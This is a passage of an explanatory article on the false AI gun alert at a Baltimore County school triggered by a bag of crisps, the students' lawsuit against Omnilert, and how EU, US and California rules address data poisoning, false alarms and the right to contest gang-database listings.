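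Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspectors noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message, and the principal told them she had noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspectors also found the district loses control of an alert once police are involved.

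The reviewers corrected the mistake within two minutes, but a second report was made by telephone, outside the system that held the correction. The inspectors recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff view them in the Omnilert app, and training school executives and police twice a year. In Charles County, Maryland, by contrast, alerts go only to the security team, according to a news story reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch. The county's security director said there had been no false positives, though he may have meant none that led to a response.

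### What the 99% figure means

The inspectors found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawsuit describes this as more than 99% false positives. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* gives the 99% figure as the inspectors' own finding. An alert that needs no police call is close to a false positive but not quite the same, since it could correctly show a toy gun or an officer's holstered pistol.

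The students' lawyer said there were 12 false positives a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The Banner reports 9,500 cameras, so each would raise a false alarm about once every two years. That is still enough to give reviewers a steady supply of harmless alerts, which would make poisoning harder to notice. If staff already cancel more than 99 in every 100 alerts, a few extra cancellations a week will look normal unless someone sorts the cancelled alerts by place, time and the people involved.

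Allen's grandfather suspected that the system had flagged Allen because he is Black. The inspectors found no bias. According to the Banner, they reasoned that the software does not consider race or gender and looks only at a moving object. This is weak evidence, because a network can learn features linked to race from pixels alone, as the poisoning experiments on faces showed. Differences in skin tone or lighting could also affect how often it mistakes an object for a gun. Comparing false-alarm rates for different groups of students would test for bias directly.

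Human review would also help less with alerts that don't come with a picture. The officials at Kenwood could look at the picture and see a bag of crisps. An officer who receives an alert about "suspicious" travel has only a map of ordinary journeys, which doesn't show whether the classifier has learned from false records.

### The lawsuit

On 17 November 2026 the four students, all of whom are Black, sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the complaint, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. That rating alone does not mean that nine in ten such alerts show a gun.

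The students allege unlawful searches, false arrest and negligence. They say the principal forwarded a screenshot more than ten minutes after the alert was cancelled, and that the responding officers had it but didn't review it before drawing their guns. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". No court has ruled on these allegations. Omnilert has apologised for what the students went through, while noting that school staff cancelled the alert and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It earlier said the system "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

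The students want damages and an order stopping the county from using Omnilert until it has adequate procedures. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers propose entering cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. Either step could have stopped the response at Kenwood. The lawyers also want officers to know when a call began with an AI alert, and schools to publish their errors.

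### Which rules apply

The AI Act is binding and explicitly covers data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change their results, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If a system keeps learning, its provider must also reduce the risk of biased results feeding back into later inputs.

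Article 10, on data quality, fits insider falsification better, because an officer with permission to enter records isn't obviously an unauthorised third party. It requires providers to document where data came from and how they prepared and labelled it, and to look for biases that could harm people. Training and test data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, which include false gang labels no matter who entered them.

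Neither article sets a maximum false-alarm rate. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions (European Commission, *Article 15*), but an overall figure could hide the damage shown in the audit above. Article 13 requires them to report performance on specific groups only "when appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

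The rules for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. The July 2026 amendments moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act's original text required systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

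Two American documents give more technical detail but are not binding. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and describes possible defences and their limits. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends tracking the origin of data in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, and checking hashes whenever data moves. It also covers attackers who buy expired web addresses listed in a public dataset and replace the files there. Checking the files against hashes recorded when the dataset was made would reveal the replacement, but would not detect a false police report that was already in the data.

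| Rules | Binding? | Police | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes, for the uses listed as high-risk | Not if that is the system's only purpose |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Joint guidance of May 2025 | No | Voluntary | Advice for agencies that run such systems |
| California's gang-database law | Yes | Yes, for shared gang databases | No |

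### What a flagged person can demand

California law lets people challenge being listed in a shared gang database. Under section 186.34 of the state's Penal Code, police must write to a person before adding them, and also to a parent or guardian if the person is under 18. The letter must give the basis for the listing and explain how to contest it. Police can withhold the letter if sending it would compromise an active criminal investigation or endanger a child. Anyone can also ask whether an agency has listed them, and the agency has 30 days to answer.

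A person who disagrees can send the agency documents and ask it to remove the entry. If the agency refuses, or doesn't reply within 30 days, the person has 90 days to go to court. Under section 186.35, the agency must then show by clear and convincing evidence that the person belongs to a gang or is associated with one. If it fails, the judge orders it to remove the name.

The police bear the burden of proof, which matters because few people can prove that they are not in a gang. But the judge considers only the agency's stated reasons, the person's documents and both sides' arguments. Someone whose card records an invented admission may need the officer's video, which the police hold, to disprove it.

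The law also covers only the database entry. It doesn't require an agency to retrain any classifier trained on that entry, correct other people's scores or withdraw earlier alerts. A person whose name was removed could still get a high score from a classifier trained on the old entry, and so could a neighbour with similar records who was never in the database and never received a letter.

In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision, but the right doesn't entitle anyone to inspect the training records. Other laws can restrict the right, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Police systems go in a non-public part of the EU's register, so a person may not know that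 one was used.

Drivers in the United States who are flagged for their routes face the same difficulty. Grace Knowles only learned that a system had flagged her number plate because the agent who stopped her told her.
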